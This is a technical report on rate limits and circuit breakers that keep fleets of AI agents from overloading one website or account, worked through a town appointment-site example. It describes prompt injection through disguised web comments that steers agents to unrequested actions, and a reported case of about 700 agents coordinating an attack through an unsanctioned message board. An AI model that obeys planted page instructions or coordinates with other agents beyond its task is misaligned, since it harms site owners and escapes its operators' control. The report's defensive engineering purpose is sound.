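# Browser and Gateway Circuit Breakers for Limiting the Rate and Reach of AI Agent Actions

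## Why one target can be hit by many agent actions at once

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions, such as clicks, web requests and calls to other programs, to reach a goal. The company or person who runs agents, called the operator, may run one or many thousands. Sometimes the agents' actions reach the same website, service or account, called the target, within a short time. A burst is a rise in these actions well above what is normal or safe for the target. An error, an instruction, or many people wanting the same thing at the same time can cause one.

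A circuit breaker monitors a stream of actions, stops the whole stream when a set condition holds, and later tests whether it may resume. Software engineers have long used circuit breakers between programs that depend on one another. A breaker could also sit in the browser an agent uses, or in a gateway, a server that traffic must pass through and that can count, delay or refuse it. Gateways are common on the web, but breakers that keep many agents from overwhelming one target are much rarer, and much of what one can say about them is inference from older systems.

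### How an agent acts

A plain chatbot stops after returning text, while an agent repeats a loop of planning, acting, reflecting and improving, as *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) describes it. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 30 widely used products as of the end of 2025. To be included, a product had to make at least three tool calls reliably on its own and work from a general task without step-by-step instructions.

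Some agents act through a web browser. *Mind the Web* (Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) describes how they work in a loop. The agent collects the content of the current page, either from the page's underlying structure or from a screenshot, and sends it to the model with the user's original task. The model returns an instruction, such as to click the button labelled "Continue". The agent carries it out and starts again with whatever page comes up. The website receives ordinary web traffic. A click on a link becomes a request for a page, and the page usually makes the browser fetch images and scripts too, so one action can produce many requests.

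Shapira and colleagues distinguish three browser setups for agents. An agent can work as an extension inside the user's own browser, with its open tabs and logged-in accounts. It can also open a fresh browser on the user's machine or use an isolated browser on a remote server.

Other actions are tool calls. A tool is a function that a program offers to the model, such as a database search. The Model Context Protocol is a widely used standard for connecting models to tools, and 20 of the 30 products in the index supported it. Its documentation calls tools "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and call them without a person choosing each one. When the tool is on another machine, the call travels as a web request that contains the tool's name and arguments. Since the July 2026 version of the standard, the request must also give the method and the tool's name in its headers, the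 labelled lines before the content (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A gateway can therefore count calls to a given tool without reading the content.

Lazer and colleagues describe systems in which a coordinating agent hands parts of a job to several others that work in parallel, so one sentence from one user can set off several streams of requests.

### The path of one request

When an agent asks a town's website for available appointments, the request starts in the agent's browser or in the software that makes its tool calls. If the operator has an operator-side gateway, which handles its agents' outgoing traffic, the request goes there next. It then crosses the internet to a target-side gateway, which receives the site's requests from all senders, and then reaches the server that holds the appointments. The answer returns by the same route.

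This report uses the terms "operator-side gateway" and "target-side gateway" because products for AI agents are called gateways on either side. IETF's *RFC 9110*, the 2022 standard for HTTP, the protocol that carries web traffic, uses "gateway" or "reverse proxy" only for the machine in front of the site. It calls the machine on the sender's side a "proxy", which the client chooses, usually through its own settings. *Proxy server*, a page in MDN, Mozilla's reference for web developers, calls the machine on the sender's side a "forward proxy" and the one in front of the site a "reverse proxy".

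The client chooses its proxy, and an operator-side gateway controls only the traffic that goes through it. If an agent can change its own settings, the operator therefore has to close the other routes out of the network. Encryption can also limit what the gateway can count. A gateway can act as a "tunnel", the standard's term for a blind relay that passes encrypted traffic along unchanged. It can then count connections to a site but not the separate actions inside them.

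HTTP is also stateless, which means that each request can be understood on its own. A server must not assume that two requests on one connection come from the same program, unless the connection is secured and specific to that program. Nothing in a single request marks it as part of a burst, so detecting one requires counting requests and deciding which ones to count together.

Each of the three positions can count different actions. A browser can count the actions of the agent that uses it. An operator-side gateway can count the actions of all the operator's agents across all targets. A target-side gateway can count all requests to its own site, but often cannot tell who sent them. Staufer and colleagues found that only 7 of the 30 products published stable identifying strings and network addresses that let a site recognise them, while 6 used Chrome-like identification and home or local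 addresses. Sites used to catch automated visitors partly by their inhuman request rates. In *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026), Pattison, Boulos and colleagues argue that agents that operate real browsers have undermined sites' ability to tell agents from people. A site has little evidence for identifying an agent that sends one request every half-minute from its user's own browser.

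AI agent traffic rose 41.5% in the third quarter of 2026, according to figures from DataDome, which sells bot protection (Pogorelec, 2026, *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta*).

### Four causes of a burst

A single agent can hit the same target many times if it gets stuck in a loop. For example, an agent submits a booking form, gets an error because the date is in the wrong format, and submits the same form again. Its program doesn't limit retries, so it continues all night.

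Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, searched the code of 6,549 agent projects for loops that could repeat model calls or other actions with no firm limit. They confirmed 68 instances in 47 projects. Common agent frameworks offer limits, but developers leave them out, set them badly or put them where they do not cover the loop. The researchers found these faults by analysing code, not by observing floods of actions. Most of the faults would hurt the operator first, since 65 of the 68 could run up charges and tie up the model, while only 5 could exhaust an outside tool's rate limit. Loops are therefore a cause of bursts, though probably a minor one for third-party sites.

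They are also the easiest of the four to catch. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends setting a hard cap on steps, such as 50 per task, and checking whether the same tool call recurs with the same arguments within a short window.

**Many users can want the same thing at once.** If a town releases new appointments at 9 a.m. and 600 residents have each told an assistant to take the first free slot, the simultaneous requests can bring the site down within a minute, even though every agent is doing what its user asked.

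None of these agents is faulty, so inspecting them one at a time would not reveal the problem. Public offices already face a slower version of it. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) attributes that version mostly to AI-written text that people submit by hand.

Hostile web content can send many agents to the same target. For example, someone disguises a comment on a popular travel article as a site notice telling readers to confirm the opening hours on the town's booking page before they go on. Every agent that summarises the article for a user then loads the booking page, though no user asked it to.

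The weakness behind this example is well established. Shapira and colleagues planted instructions in ordinary web content, such as comments and advertisements, and phrased them as help with the user's task instead of as an order to abandon it. They tested four agents and report success rates of 80 to 100% across different harmful outcomes, including leaking passwords and switching on a camera. An attacker only needed to be able to post on a public page. I infer from how the technique works that it could also steer many agents to one site at the same time, if they all read the same page within a few minutes.

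**Agents can work together on an unintended goal.** For example, twenty agents share a notebook while testing a copy of a booking system, and one writes that the live site probably holds the answers. The others divide the live site's pages among themselves and start probing them without being told to.

In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents took part in a coordinated attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the channel they used to coordinate as an unsanctioned message board.

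A looping agent can be detected by its own action count, which is abnormally high. When a burst comes from shared demand, hostile content or cooperating agents, each agent may act at a reasonable rate, and only the total number of actions against the target is abnormal.

### Rate and reach

Rate is the number of actions in a period. Reach is the number and kind of different targets that an agent or group of agents can act on. An agent that requests one page 600 times in a minute has a high rate but touches a single target. An agent that sends one request to each of 600 sites has a wide reach, and no site's operator would notice anything odd in that site's traffic. A high rate can overload a server, while a wide reach can spread one mistake, such as a wrongly addressed cancellation, to hundreds of places. The kind of target also matters because an agent could do more harm with an account that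 can pay invoices than with a page of opening hours.

A rate limit caps the number of actions in a period and refuses or delays any beyond the cap. A circuit breaker stops all actions when a set condition is met and later tests whether they may resume. Fault isolation divides a system so that a failure in one part cannot spread to the others. A manual off switch lets a person stop the agents.

The off switch is the most familiar of these, but Staufer and colleagues found a documented way to pause or stop only 20 of the 30 products they studied. Four autonomous products had no documented way to stop them, and on some business platforms the only options were to stop every agent or withdraw the whole deployment.

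In AI research, "circuit breaker" also refers to a method of training a model so that its internal processing is interrupted when it is about to produce harmful output. A circuit breaker in a browser or gateway acts on the model's traffic without changing the model.

### The appointment site

Suppose a town's appointment site can serve 5 requests a second. An operator runs 600 agents, each of which sends the site one request every 30 seconds to look for a free slot. Each agent sends only 2 requests a minute, well below the operator's limit of 10 per agent. Together, however, they send 600 ÷ 30 = 20 requests a second, four times what the site can serve.

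*N* agents that each send one request every *T* seconds produce *N*/*T* requests a second, and they overload a site when *N*/*T* exceeds its capacity *C*. If each agent sends one request every 30 seconds, this site can handle at most 150 agents, even with no human visitors. The operator's limit fails because it does not account for *N*. If all 600 agents used their full allowance, they would send 100 requests a second without exceeding it. A per-agent limit strict enough to protect the site would allow each agent one request every two minutes, and the operator would have to tighten it again with every agent it added.

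The overload also builds up. Each second, 15 more requests arrive than the site can serve. If the site queues them, 900 are waiting after one minute, and clearing those would take three minutes even if every agent stopped immediately. If a person needs five minutes to notice the overload and reach the off switch, the agents will have sent 6,000 requests, and 4,500 of them will still be waiting.

Twenty requests a second is also an average, and the load stays at that level only if the agents are spread evenly over the half-minute. If they all start at nine o'clock, 600 requests arrive almost together. The site needs two minutes to work through them, but the next 600 arrive after 30 seconds.

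Each agent's browser shows only two harmless requests a minute. The operator's gateway can count 20 requests a second going to one address, but the operator has no particular reason to know that the address can handle only 5. The town knows this limit, and its own gateway can count the same 20 requests. But if the agents work from their users' browsers, the traffic looks like 600 residents who each check the page now and then.

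## Rate limits: how many actions are allowed in a period

The town's gateway counts 20 requests a second at the appointment site, and a rate limit would let it act on that count. Four common methods of rate limiting are the fixed window, the sliding window, the token bucket and the leaky bucket. All four are older than AI agents and in everyday use on the web. They differ mainly in how large a burst of requests they let through.

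### Fixed and sliding windows

With a fixed window, the gateway keeps one counter. It adds one for each request it accepts, refuses requests once the counter reaches the limit, and resets the counter to zero when the next period starts. If the limit is 100 a minute and 100 requests arrive at 9:00:58, all of them pass. The counter resets at 9:01:00, and another 100 requests pass at 9:01:01. The site has received 200 requests in about three seconds, and at 5 a second, processing them takes 40 seconds. *Designing Scalable Rate Limiting Systems* (Guan, 2026) rates the method's accuracy as low because of this doubling.

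Some software starts the minute at the first request instead of on the clock. *Rate Limiting Strategies*, from the documentation of the programming library limits, describes this kind of window. A sender can still group requests around the end of the minute. If the limit is 100 requests a minute, a sender can make one request, wait 59 seconds, make 99 more, and make another 100 two seconds later.

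A sliding window has no boundary to exploit. The gateway stores the time of every request it accepts. When a new request arrives, the gateway deletes the times that are more than a minute old, counts what remains, and accepts the request if the count is below 100. No stretch of 60 seconds can then contain more than 100 accepted requests, though all 100 can still come in the same second. Storing these times takes more memory than fixed windows do. Guan calculates that a limit of 100 requests for each of a million users takes 800 MB, compared with 16 MB for fixed windows.

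A version that uses less memory keeps only two totals, one for the current minute and one for the previous minute, and uses them to estimate the number of requests in the last 60 seconds. Fifteen seconds into a minute, three-quarters of the last 60 seconds fall in the previous minute, so the gateway adds three-quarters of the previous total to the current one. This estimate assumes that the previous minute's requests were evenly spread. If all 100 came in the last second of that minute, then half a minute later the gateway counts them as 50 and allows 50 more, for a total of 150 requests in about 30 seconds.

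Cloudflare's *How we built rate limiting capable of scaling to millions of domains* explains why the company, which runs gateways in front of many websites, chose sliding windows. Scrimba, a site that teaches programming, repeats Cloudflare's finding that the sliding-window estimate gave a different answer from an exact count for only 0.003% of 400 million requests. Those requests were ordinary traffic from 270,000 sources. Requests from agents started together by one timer would be less evenly spread, so the error could be larger.

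### The token bucket

A token bucket has separate settings for the long-run rate and the size of a burst. The bucket holds at most *b* tokens and gains *r* tokens a second until it is full. Each action uses one token. If the bucket is empty, the gateway refuses the action or holds it until a token arrives. In Guan's version, the gateway stores only the number of tokens and the time of the last update. When a request comes in, the gateway adds *r* times the number of seconds since that update to the stored count and caps the total at *b*.

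This gives a bound on what can pass in any stretch of *t* seconds. The bucket starts the stretch with at most *b* tokens and gains at most *rt* during it. Every action uses a token, and the number of tokens can't fall below zero. Therefore:

actions passed in *t* seconds ≤ *b* + *rt*

A sender reaches the bound by waiting until the bucket is full, spending all *b* tokens at once, and then using each new token as it arrives. Over a long period, *b* has little effect on the average rate, which can't stay above *r*. *Token Bucket Rate Limiting*, a chapter of a university networking textbook, draws the bound as a line with slope *r* that starts at height *b*.

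If a limit of "100 a minute" is implemented as a bucket that holds 100 tokens and refills at 100 a minute, it can pass 200 actions in one minute, 100 from the stored tokens and 100 from the refill. That is as many as the fixed window can pass. To guarantee at most 100 actions in any minute, the capacity and one minute's refill must add up to no more than 100, for example a capacity of 20 and a refill of 80 a minute.

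An operator whose requests pass through such a bucket can plan to avoid refusals. *Planning Ahead Under Rate Limits* (2026), on scheduling fleets of agents under a model provider's quota, proves that a bucket with capacity *L* and a refill of *L* a minute never refuses a fleet that uses at most *L* in every 60 seconds. Suppose it did refuse a request, *s* seconds after it was last full. The fleet must then have tried to use more than *L* + *Ls*/60 in those *s* seconds. But at most 1 + *s*/60 one-minute windows cover that period, and the fleet used at most *L* in each, which is a contradiction. The result depends on requests arriving with the same spacing as when they were sent. According to the textbook, congestion can bunch traffic together so that it breaks a limit it met earlier in the network.

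Token buckets already limit how fast many agents can run. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI models while they are in use, lists Anthropic's limits for each customer organisation, which cap requests per minute and the amount of text going into and out of the model. Anthropic's hosted agents have separate limits of 300 "create" requests and 600 "read" requests a minute. All these limits slow agents down, but they count only what is sent to Anthropic's own service. A single model response can still start a script that sends a thousand requests to other sites.

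### The leaky bucket and the generic cell rate algorithm

Engineers use the name "leaky bucket" for two methods. In one, each action adds a unit of water to a bucket that leaks *r* units a second, and the gateway refuses any action that would make the bucket overflow. The water level always equals *b* minus the number of tokens in a token bucket with the same settings, so both buckets refuse exactly the same actions.

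In the other method, the bucket is a queue. Requests wait in it and leave at a steady rate of *r* per second, and the gateway rejects new ones only when the queue is full. The target receives an even stream, but the senders have to wait.

The generic cell rate algorithm makes the same decisions as the overflow version and needs to store only one number, a time. Telecommunications engineers standardised it for networks that carry data in small cells of equal size. At *r* actions a second, evenly spaced actions would come every *T* = 1/*r* seconds. The gateway remembers when the next one is due:

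1. If an action arrives on time or late, the gateway accepts it.
2. If it arrives early by no more than a tolerance *τ*, the gateway accepts it too. If it is earlier than that, the gateway refuses it and leaves the due time alone.
3. After accepting an action, the gateway takes the old due time or the actual arrival, whichever is later, and sets the new due time *T* seconds after it.

Setting *τ* = (*b* − 1)*T* reproduces a bucket of capacity *b*. With *r* = 4 a second and *b* = 20, *T* is 0.25 seconds and *τ* is 4.75 seconds. If 21 requests arrive together after a quiet period, the first 20 push the due time 5 seconds ahead. The gateway refuses the 21st because it is 5 seconds early, more than the 4.75 seconds allowed. The gateway can also use the stored time to calculate how long the sender has to wait, here 0.25 seconds.

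Let's Encrypt, which issues the free certificates that many websites use for encryption, decided in 2015 to count certificates per registered domain per week. Domains cost money, so a requester can't cheaply escape the limit by registering new ones. Let's Encrypt later moved its limits to a virtual scheduling algorithm from the mid-1990s (Let's Encrypt, 2025).

Cloudflare rejected the leaky bucket because its two settings were hard to tune and the company's storage system couldn't carry out the necessary steps as one indivisible operation. When the steps are separate, two simultaneous requests can both read the same level and both pass.

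### A cap on simultaneous actions

A rate limit restricts how many actions can start in a period, while a concurrency cap restricts how many can be in progress at once. To enforce a concurrency cap, the gateway adds one to a count when a request begins and subtracts one when the response comes back. It accepts no new requests while the count is at the cap.

If the cap on simultaneous requests is *c* and each request takes *s* seconds, at most *c*/*s* requests a second get through. A cap of 10 allows 5 a second to a site that answers in two seconds. If the site slows to ten seconds, the same cap allows only 1 a second without anyone changing a setting, whereas a rate limit of 5 a second would still allow 5. The cap is weak when the site answers quickly. If each answer takes a twentieth of a second, a cap of 10 allows 200 requests a second, so it would barely slow an agent cancelling appointments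 one after another.

Limits on the request rate and on the number of simultaneous calls work well together. *HiveMind* (2026) describes a proxy that uses both for agents sharing access to a model provider. The proxy counts requests in a sliding window and, when the window is full, holds new ones until the oldest entry expires. It also adjusts the number of simultaneous calls based on the provider's response times, raising it in small steps and lowering it in large ones, as internet connections do to adapt to congestion.

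### One bucket per agent or one for the site

Suppose the operator of the 600 agents enforces its limit of 10 requests a minute with a separate token bucket for each agent. Each bucket holds 10 tokens and refills at 10 a minute. Each agent takes one token every 30 seconds, which is long enough for the bucket to gain five, so no bucket drops below 9. The gateway refuses nothing, and all 1,200 requests of the first minute go to a site that can serve 300.

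Now suppose the town's gateway keeps a single bucket for all traffic to the site, with *r* = 4 a second and *b* = 20. Requests arrive at 20 a second, so the bucket is empty after 1.25 seconds, when 25 have passed. After that, 4 a second get through. In the first minute the gateway passes at most 20 + 4 × 60 = 260 of the 1,200 requests and refuses the other 940. The site falls about 19 requests behind, a wait of just under four seconds, and catches up about 20 seconds after the start. It can catch up only because *r* is below the site's capacity of 5 a second, and at *r* = 5 the backlog would remain.

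The bucket can pass at most 260 requests in a minute, but it passes fewer when requests arrive in bursts. If all the agents send their requests at exactly 9:00:00 and again at 9:00:30, the bucket passes 20 each time, so the site serves 40 requests in that minute and is idle for most of it. A queue that released 4 requests a second would keep the site busy, but the last of the first 600 requests would wait two and a half minutes, and another 600 would join the queue every half-minute.

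The limit also affects people who use the site by hand. If residents send 1 request a second alongside the agents' 20, all the requests compete for the same 4 tokens a second, and about four in five of the residents' requests fail. The operator could prevent this by putting the shared bucket in its own gateway, where it would limit only the agents. The operator would need to know how many requests the site can handle, and if its traffic left through several gateways, those gateways would have to share one count.

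### How a gateway refuses a request

*Additional HTTP Status Codes* (Nottingham and Fielding, 2012) defines the status code 429, "Too Many Requests", which a server can return when a client exceeds a rate limit. The response may include a Retry-After header, which gives the waiting time in seconds or as a date. In the standard's example, a site allows each logged-in user 50 requests an hour and tells the client to wait 3,600 seconds. The server decides how to identify users and count requests. It doesn't have to respond to requests over the limit, because sending a 429 uses resources and a server under attack may do better to drop the connection.

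Retry-After can also accompany status 503, which means that the server is overloaded or down for maintenance, according to http.dev's *Retry-After*. For the appointment site, 503 might be the more accurate response, because an agent that has sent two requests in a minute hasn't sent too many. The gateway refuses it because of the other 599 agents' requests.

A server sends a 429 only after the client has gone over the limit. *RateLimit header fields for HTTP* (Polli, Martinez and Miller, 2026) proposes two headers that would let the server warn the client earlier. One states the policy, such as 100 requests per 60 seconds, and the other states how much of the quota remains and for how long. A server could count simultaneous requests this way too. The proposal was still a draft in May 2026. It includes a separate kind of 429 for a pattern of requests that looks unintentional or malicious,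 which would let a gateway distinguish a suspected burst from an ordinary overrun. Polli and colleagues point out that the headers don't prevent anyone from sending requests. An agent can also ignore Retry-After.

**The gateway has to refuse an action before it has any effect.** Suppose a gateway passes a booking to the site, and only then checks the agent's limit and returns a 429 because the agent is over it. The agent's software treats the 429 as a failed booking and retries, and the resident ends up with two appointments.

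*OpenPort Protocol* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) specifies this order for gateways that give agents access to an application's tools. The gateway must check the limit before it runs any part of the tool or creates a draft, which is the record of a requested change that waits for a person's approval. If it created the draft first, a runaway agent could flood reviewers with drafts even while the gateway refused its requests. The specification also has clients reuse the same identifying key when they retry a request, so that the retry can't carry out the change twice.

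OpenPort requires a rate limit for each combination of credential and network address but does not prescribe an algorithm. Its reference software allows 240 requests per 60 seconds. Zhu and colleagues call this a fixed window, but their formula counts the requests accepted in the last 60 seconds, so it is a sliding window.

How much traffic that limit allows to a target depends on how the operator assigns credentials. If all 600 agents use one credential from one address, they share 240 requests a minute, or 4 a second, which the appointment site could handle. If each agent has its own credential, the limit allows them 144,000 requests a minute in total. OpenPort recommends further limits per tool, per customer and per type of request, but doesn't require them.

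### A test of a limit on agent tool calls

AgentWall is a program that checks a local agent's tool calls before they run. In *AgentWall*, Aravind (2026) tested a rate limit of 30 calls in 60 seconds by sending 35 calls to the tool that executes commands. The program allowed the first 30 and denied the other five, and its log recorded the same result. The decision took about a tenth of a millisecond, so a check of this kind adds very little delay.

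The test shows little more than that the counter works. A fixed window, a sliding window and a token bucket with 30 tokens would all have produced the same result, because the test never crossed a window boundary or waited for tokens to refill. A script sent the calls and no AI model took part, so the test doesn't show how an agent would react to a refusal. A real agent might switch to another tool, where it would have a fresh allowance because AgentWall counts each tool separately. All the calls came from one computer and went through one copy of the program, so the test gives no evidence about a burst of calls from several agents or through several gateways at once.

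### What a rate limit misses

A rate limit does not prevent a single request from doing serious harm. For example, a limit of 10 calls a minute would not stop one call that cancels every appointment in the town's calendar. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in the rate limits they propose for web agents.

Rate limits can partly address this by taking more tokens for riskier actions. Guan's token bucket lets a single action take several tokens, and OpenPort recommends smaller budgets for costly tools. On the appointment site, loading a page could take 1 token, booking 5 and cancelling 20. The limit would then apply to the total tokens used. In the first minute, the shared bucket could allow 260 page loads, 13 cancellations or some mixture. The first cancellation would still go through unless a permission rule blocked it or a person had to approve it, as with OpenPort's drafts.

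A rate limit doesn't stop activity slow enough to stay under it. In *Fixed Window, Leaky Bucket, Sliding Window*, Yadav reports finding 4,300 login attempts with stolen passwords in one hour of his logs. They came from 58 network addresses, about 74 attempts from each, and his per-address limit had never refused a request. This is one engineer's account of his own system, but the same arithmetic applies to any per-address limit. Adding a limit over a longer period helps against a slow, persistent sender. Polli and colleagues give the example of 100 requests a minute combined with 1,000 a day. A longer limit doesn't help when the sender has many addresses, because each address gets its own allowance. Only a count of login attempts across all senders would have revealed the attack Yadav describes.

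Tighter limits would catch more of this, but they would also interrupt legitimate work. An agent filling in a twelve-page benefits application may need a hundred actions in a few minutes, and if the gateway stops it on page nine, the site may log the user out and lose the form. Guan, citing engineers at the payments company Stripe, writes that rate limits suit cases where users can change their pace without changing the outcome. Many tasks people give to agents meet that condition, but some, such as booking the last free appointment, do not.

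Shapira and colleagues suggest setting the limit by task. The agent would estimate from the user's instruction how much work the task involves, and receive a matching quota of actions. Summarising a web page needs only a few actions, so an agent that started posting comments and opening unrelated sites would exceed its quota, and the system could interrupt it. The quota for filling in a long application form would be larger. Because the agent makes the estimate before reading any web page, a hostile page could not inflate it.

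They proposed this without building or testing it. Estimating is harder for open-ended tasks such as "find me a cheaper flat", where even a careful person couldn't say in advance how many pages they would need to open. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) proposes giving sites an estimate too, through a header in which the agent declares how heavily it expects to use the site. The server could then set a suitable limit instead of blocking all agents. This too is only a proposal, and site operators would need some reason to believe the declaration.

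A task-based quota is most useful when one agent does far more than its user asked because it is stuck in a loop or has been hijacked. It does much less to limit the combined demand from many agents. If 600 residents' assistants each have a quota of 10 actions, they can still send the appointment site 6,000 requests at nine o'clock.

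## Circuit breakers: when a stream of actions is stopped and how it resumes

If 600 agents are doing something harmful, a rate limit only slows them down, while a circuit breaker stops them all. Software engineers have used circuit breakers for almost twenty years, but designed them for requests that fail. Breakers that stop agents whose actions all succeed are mostly proposals.

### Three states

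The name comes from household wiring, where a breaker cuts the current when too many appliances on one circuit could overheat the wires. In *Circuit Breaker*, Fowler (2014) credits Michael Nygard, author of *Release It!* (first published in 2007), with popularising the software version. Software circuit breakers protect programs that depend on one another. If a shop's payment service hangs, every order waits for it, and the waiting orders can use up so much memory that unrelated pages fail too.

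Netflix released its own breaker software, Hystrix, in 2012. At Netflix's scale, 0.3% downtime meant 3 million failures, according to TechWell's *Hystrix* (2012). Resilience4j, for Java, and Polly, for Microsoft's .NET, have since succeeded it.

A breaker has three states. As in wiring, a closed circuit carries current and an open one does not.

- **Closed:** every request passes, and the breaker records whether it succeeded. If enough recent requests have failed, the breaker trips and becomes open.
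- **Open:** the breaker refuses every request immediately, without contacting the target. After a waiting time it becomes half-open.
- **Half-open:** the breaker passes a few trial requests and refuses the rest. If the trials succeed, it closes. If they fail, it opens again and the waiting time restarts.

Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker pattern* explains that the half-open state exists because a recovering service may handle only a little traffic at first. In Microsoft's version, a single failed trial request reopens the breaker. Resilience4j's *CircuitBreaker* describes a more lenient rule, under which the breaker waits for all the trial results and then compares their failure rate with the usual threshold.

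### The algorithm

This version follows Resilience4j's rule. The names in capitals are the settings.

```
state = CLOSED

before each request:
    if state = OPEN and now - opened_at >= WAIT:
        state = HALF_OPEN; trials = 0
    if state = OPEN:
        refuse and return
    if state = HALF_OPEN:
        if trials = TRIALS: refuse and return
        trials = trials + 1; mark the request as a trial
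    pass the request

after each result:
    if state = CLOSED:
        record it; delete results older than WINDOW
        if results >= MINIMUM and failures / results >= THRESHOLD:
            trip
    else if state = HALF_OPEN and the request was a trial:
        when all TRIALS results are in:
            if failures / TRIALS >= THRESHOLD: trip
            else: state = CLOSED; delete all results

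trip:
    state = OPEN; opened_at = now
```

The minimum volume prevents false trips in quiet periods, when a single failed request would otherwise be a 100% failure rate. Marking trial requests keeps the breaker from counting a late response to a request sent before the trip as a trial result.

Default settings vary considerably. According to Spring Cloud's *Circuit Breaker*, Hystrix trips when more than 50% of requests fail within 10 seconds, provided there were at least about 20 requests. Resilience4j measures the failure rate over the last 100 calls instead of a period of time, trips at 50%, waits 60 seconds and then allows 10 trial calls. It can also trip on slow responses, which reduces the load on a service before it stops responding. Polly's documentation page *Circuit breaker* lists defaults of a 10% failure rate among at least 100 actions in 30 seconds and a 5-second wait.

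Suppose the operator of the 600 agents puts such a breaker in its gateway, with a window of 10 seconds, a minimum of 20 results, a threshold of 50%, a wait of 60 seconds and 10 trials. A request fails if the site takes more than 10 seconds to answer. The agents send 20 requests a second and the site serves 5, so a request sent *t* seconds after the start waits about 3*t* seconds. Every request sent after the first 3.3 seconds will fail, but the gateway doesn't record the first failure until 13.3 seconds. Two seconds later, failures make up half the results in the window and the breaker trips. By then about 300 requests have reached the site, which needs another 46 seconds to clear those still waiting.

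After a minute, ten trial requests reach an idle site and succeed. The breaker closes, the agents go back to 20 requests a second, and it trips again 15 seconds later. The trials correctly showed that the site had recovered, but they couldn't show whether demand had fallen.

### Stopping actions that succeed

A classical circuit breaker mainly protects a struggling service and the programs waiting for it. If an agent cancels every appointment in a town's calendar, the site confirms each cancellation promptly, so the failure rate stays at zero and the breaker doesn't trip. A breaker for agents must therefore also trip on the number and kind of successful actions.

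The closest older pattern is the governor, which tracks actions over a period and slows those in the unsafe direction, such as deleting or blocking, so that people have time to step in. The second edition of *Release It!* (Nygard, 2018) introduces it with an outage at Reddit, where a program that starts and stops servers according to demand read an incomplete configuration and shut down nearly all of them. Reddit then limited the program to shutting down a certain percentage of servers at a time, according to DevPath's *Governor*, a course text on the pattern. A governor only slows actions, but a breaker could also distinguish safe from unsafe actions in this way.

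Writers on AI agents use "circuit breaker" loosely. In *The Semantic Training Gap* (2026), it means a cap of three rounds of tool calls per question. The cap cut the average from 11 calls to 4, and on 24 questions with known answers it never led to a factually different answer. However, a fixed cap has no waiting time and no test for when to resume. *Graph-Based Self-Healing Tool Routing for Cost-Efficient LLM Agents* (2026) gives each tool a classical three-state breaker so that agents avoid tools that are down.

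Other proposals come closer to what the appointment site needs. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for agents that manage computer systems, sets budgets for tool calls and for changes per period. Its breaker opens when repairs to the same object repeatedly fail, when the permission rules repeatedly block actions, or when a change doesn't improve the problem that prompted it. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) proposes breakers for whole economies of agents. A rapid rise in transactions between agents could trigger responses ranging from limits on the fastest agents to a pause of all non-essential activity.

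**A breaker that trips only after harm is observed can trip too late.** *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026) simulated 50 purchasing agents, each allowed orders of up to $50,000, at a company that tolerates $250,000 of total exposure. A price alert prompted all of them to buy at once. Every purchase was within the per-agent limits, but the company exceeded its tolerance in all 300 runs, reaching 2.4 times the tolerance on average. With a thousand agents, it reached 48 times. When a breaker halted all the agents once observed losses reached the tolerance, the total ended at 1.03 times the tolerance if losses were observed instantly, and at 2.2 times if they were observed 50 time steps late. The surge in purchases lasted 50 steps, so most of it was over before the delayed breaker tripped.

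Before each purchase, Mohammadi's alternative estimates the loss that would remain after any refund and reserves that amount in a shared balance. It refuses the purchase if the balance would exceed the budget. No run exceeded the budget, but only 14% of the surge got through. The method depends on good estimates, and losses can still exceed the budget if someone misdeclares the type of a purchase. A breaker for cancellations can nonetheless use the same order of steps, counting each cancellation when the agent requests it, before the site confirms it.

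### Four trip conditions on the appointment site

A breaker in the operator's gateway could trip on volume, the number of distinct agents, the share of irreversible actions or the error rate. The table applies these four measures to three incidents, using illustrative thresholds. In the first, 600 agents check the page every 30 seconds. In the second, a faulty agent cancels one appointment every two seconds. In the third, a hostile web page misleads 200 agents into booking one unneeded appointment each over ten minutes.

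| Trip condition | 600 agents checking | One agent cancelling | 200 agents booking |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 50 requests in 10 seconds | Trips after 2.5 seconds | Never trips | Never trips |
| More than 150 distinct agents in 10 minutes | Trips after 7.5 seconds | Never trips | Trips after 7.5 minutes and 150 bookings |
| More than 20% irreversible actions in a minute, out of at least 20 | Never trips | Trips after 20 cancellations | Never trips |
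| At least 50% errors in 10 seconds, out of at least 20 results | Trips after 15 seconds | Never trips | Never trips |

The volume threshold is the number of requests the site can serve in ten seconds. It stops the overload after about 50 requests, whereas the error-rate threshold lets 300 through. It would also trip if 60 assistants each loaded the page once at nine o'clock, though the site could serve all of those requests in 12 seconds.

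Counting distinct agents is the only one of the four that catches the unwanted bookings, but it does so slowly. It also has the most obvious false trip, since 200 residents' agents can trigger it by each loading one page in ten minutes, which puts almost no load on the site. If the site rarely gets 60 bookings an hour, a separate cap at that number would stop the misled agents after three minutes.

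Cancellations count as irreversible here because another resident may take the slot at once. Their share of all actions is a poor trigger for the breaker. If the faulty agent runs while the other 600 are checking the page, its 30 cancellations a minute are 2.4% of all actions, and the breaker stays closed. A cap of 10 cancellations a minute would stop the agent after about 20 seconds regardless of other traffic. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) describes a similar design for agents that grant refunds. Because many small refunds add up even with a ceiling on each one, a cap on the total over a period halts the agent until a person has reviewed it. *The Controllability Trap* (2026), on military agents, scores each tool call from 0 (fully reversible) to 1 (fully irreversible) and requires new human authorisation when the running total reaches a budget.

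The error rate is still useful for detecting a site in trouble, but some errors are normal. When 100 agents compete for 20 free slots, 80 get a "slot taken" error even though the site is working correctly. Fowler advises handling such errors in the program's regular logic and keeping them out of the breaker's count.

An operator would need to monitor several of these conditions, any one of which could trip the breaker. Choosing the thresholds from past traffic is a statistical detection problem.

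### What a trip must settle

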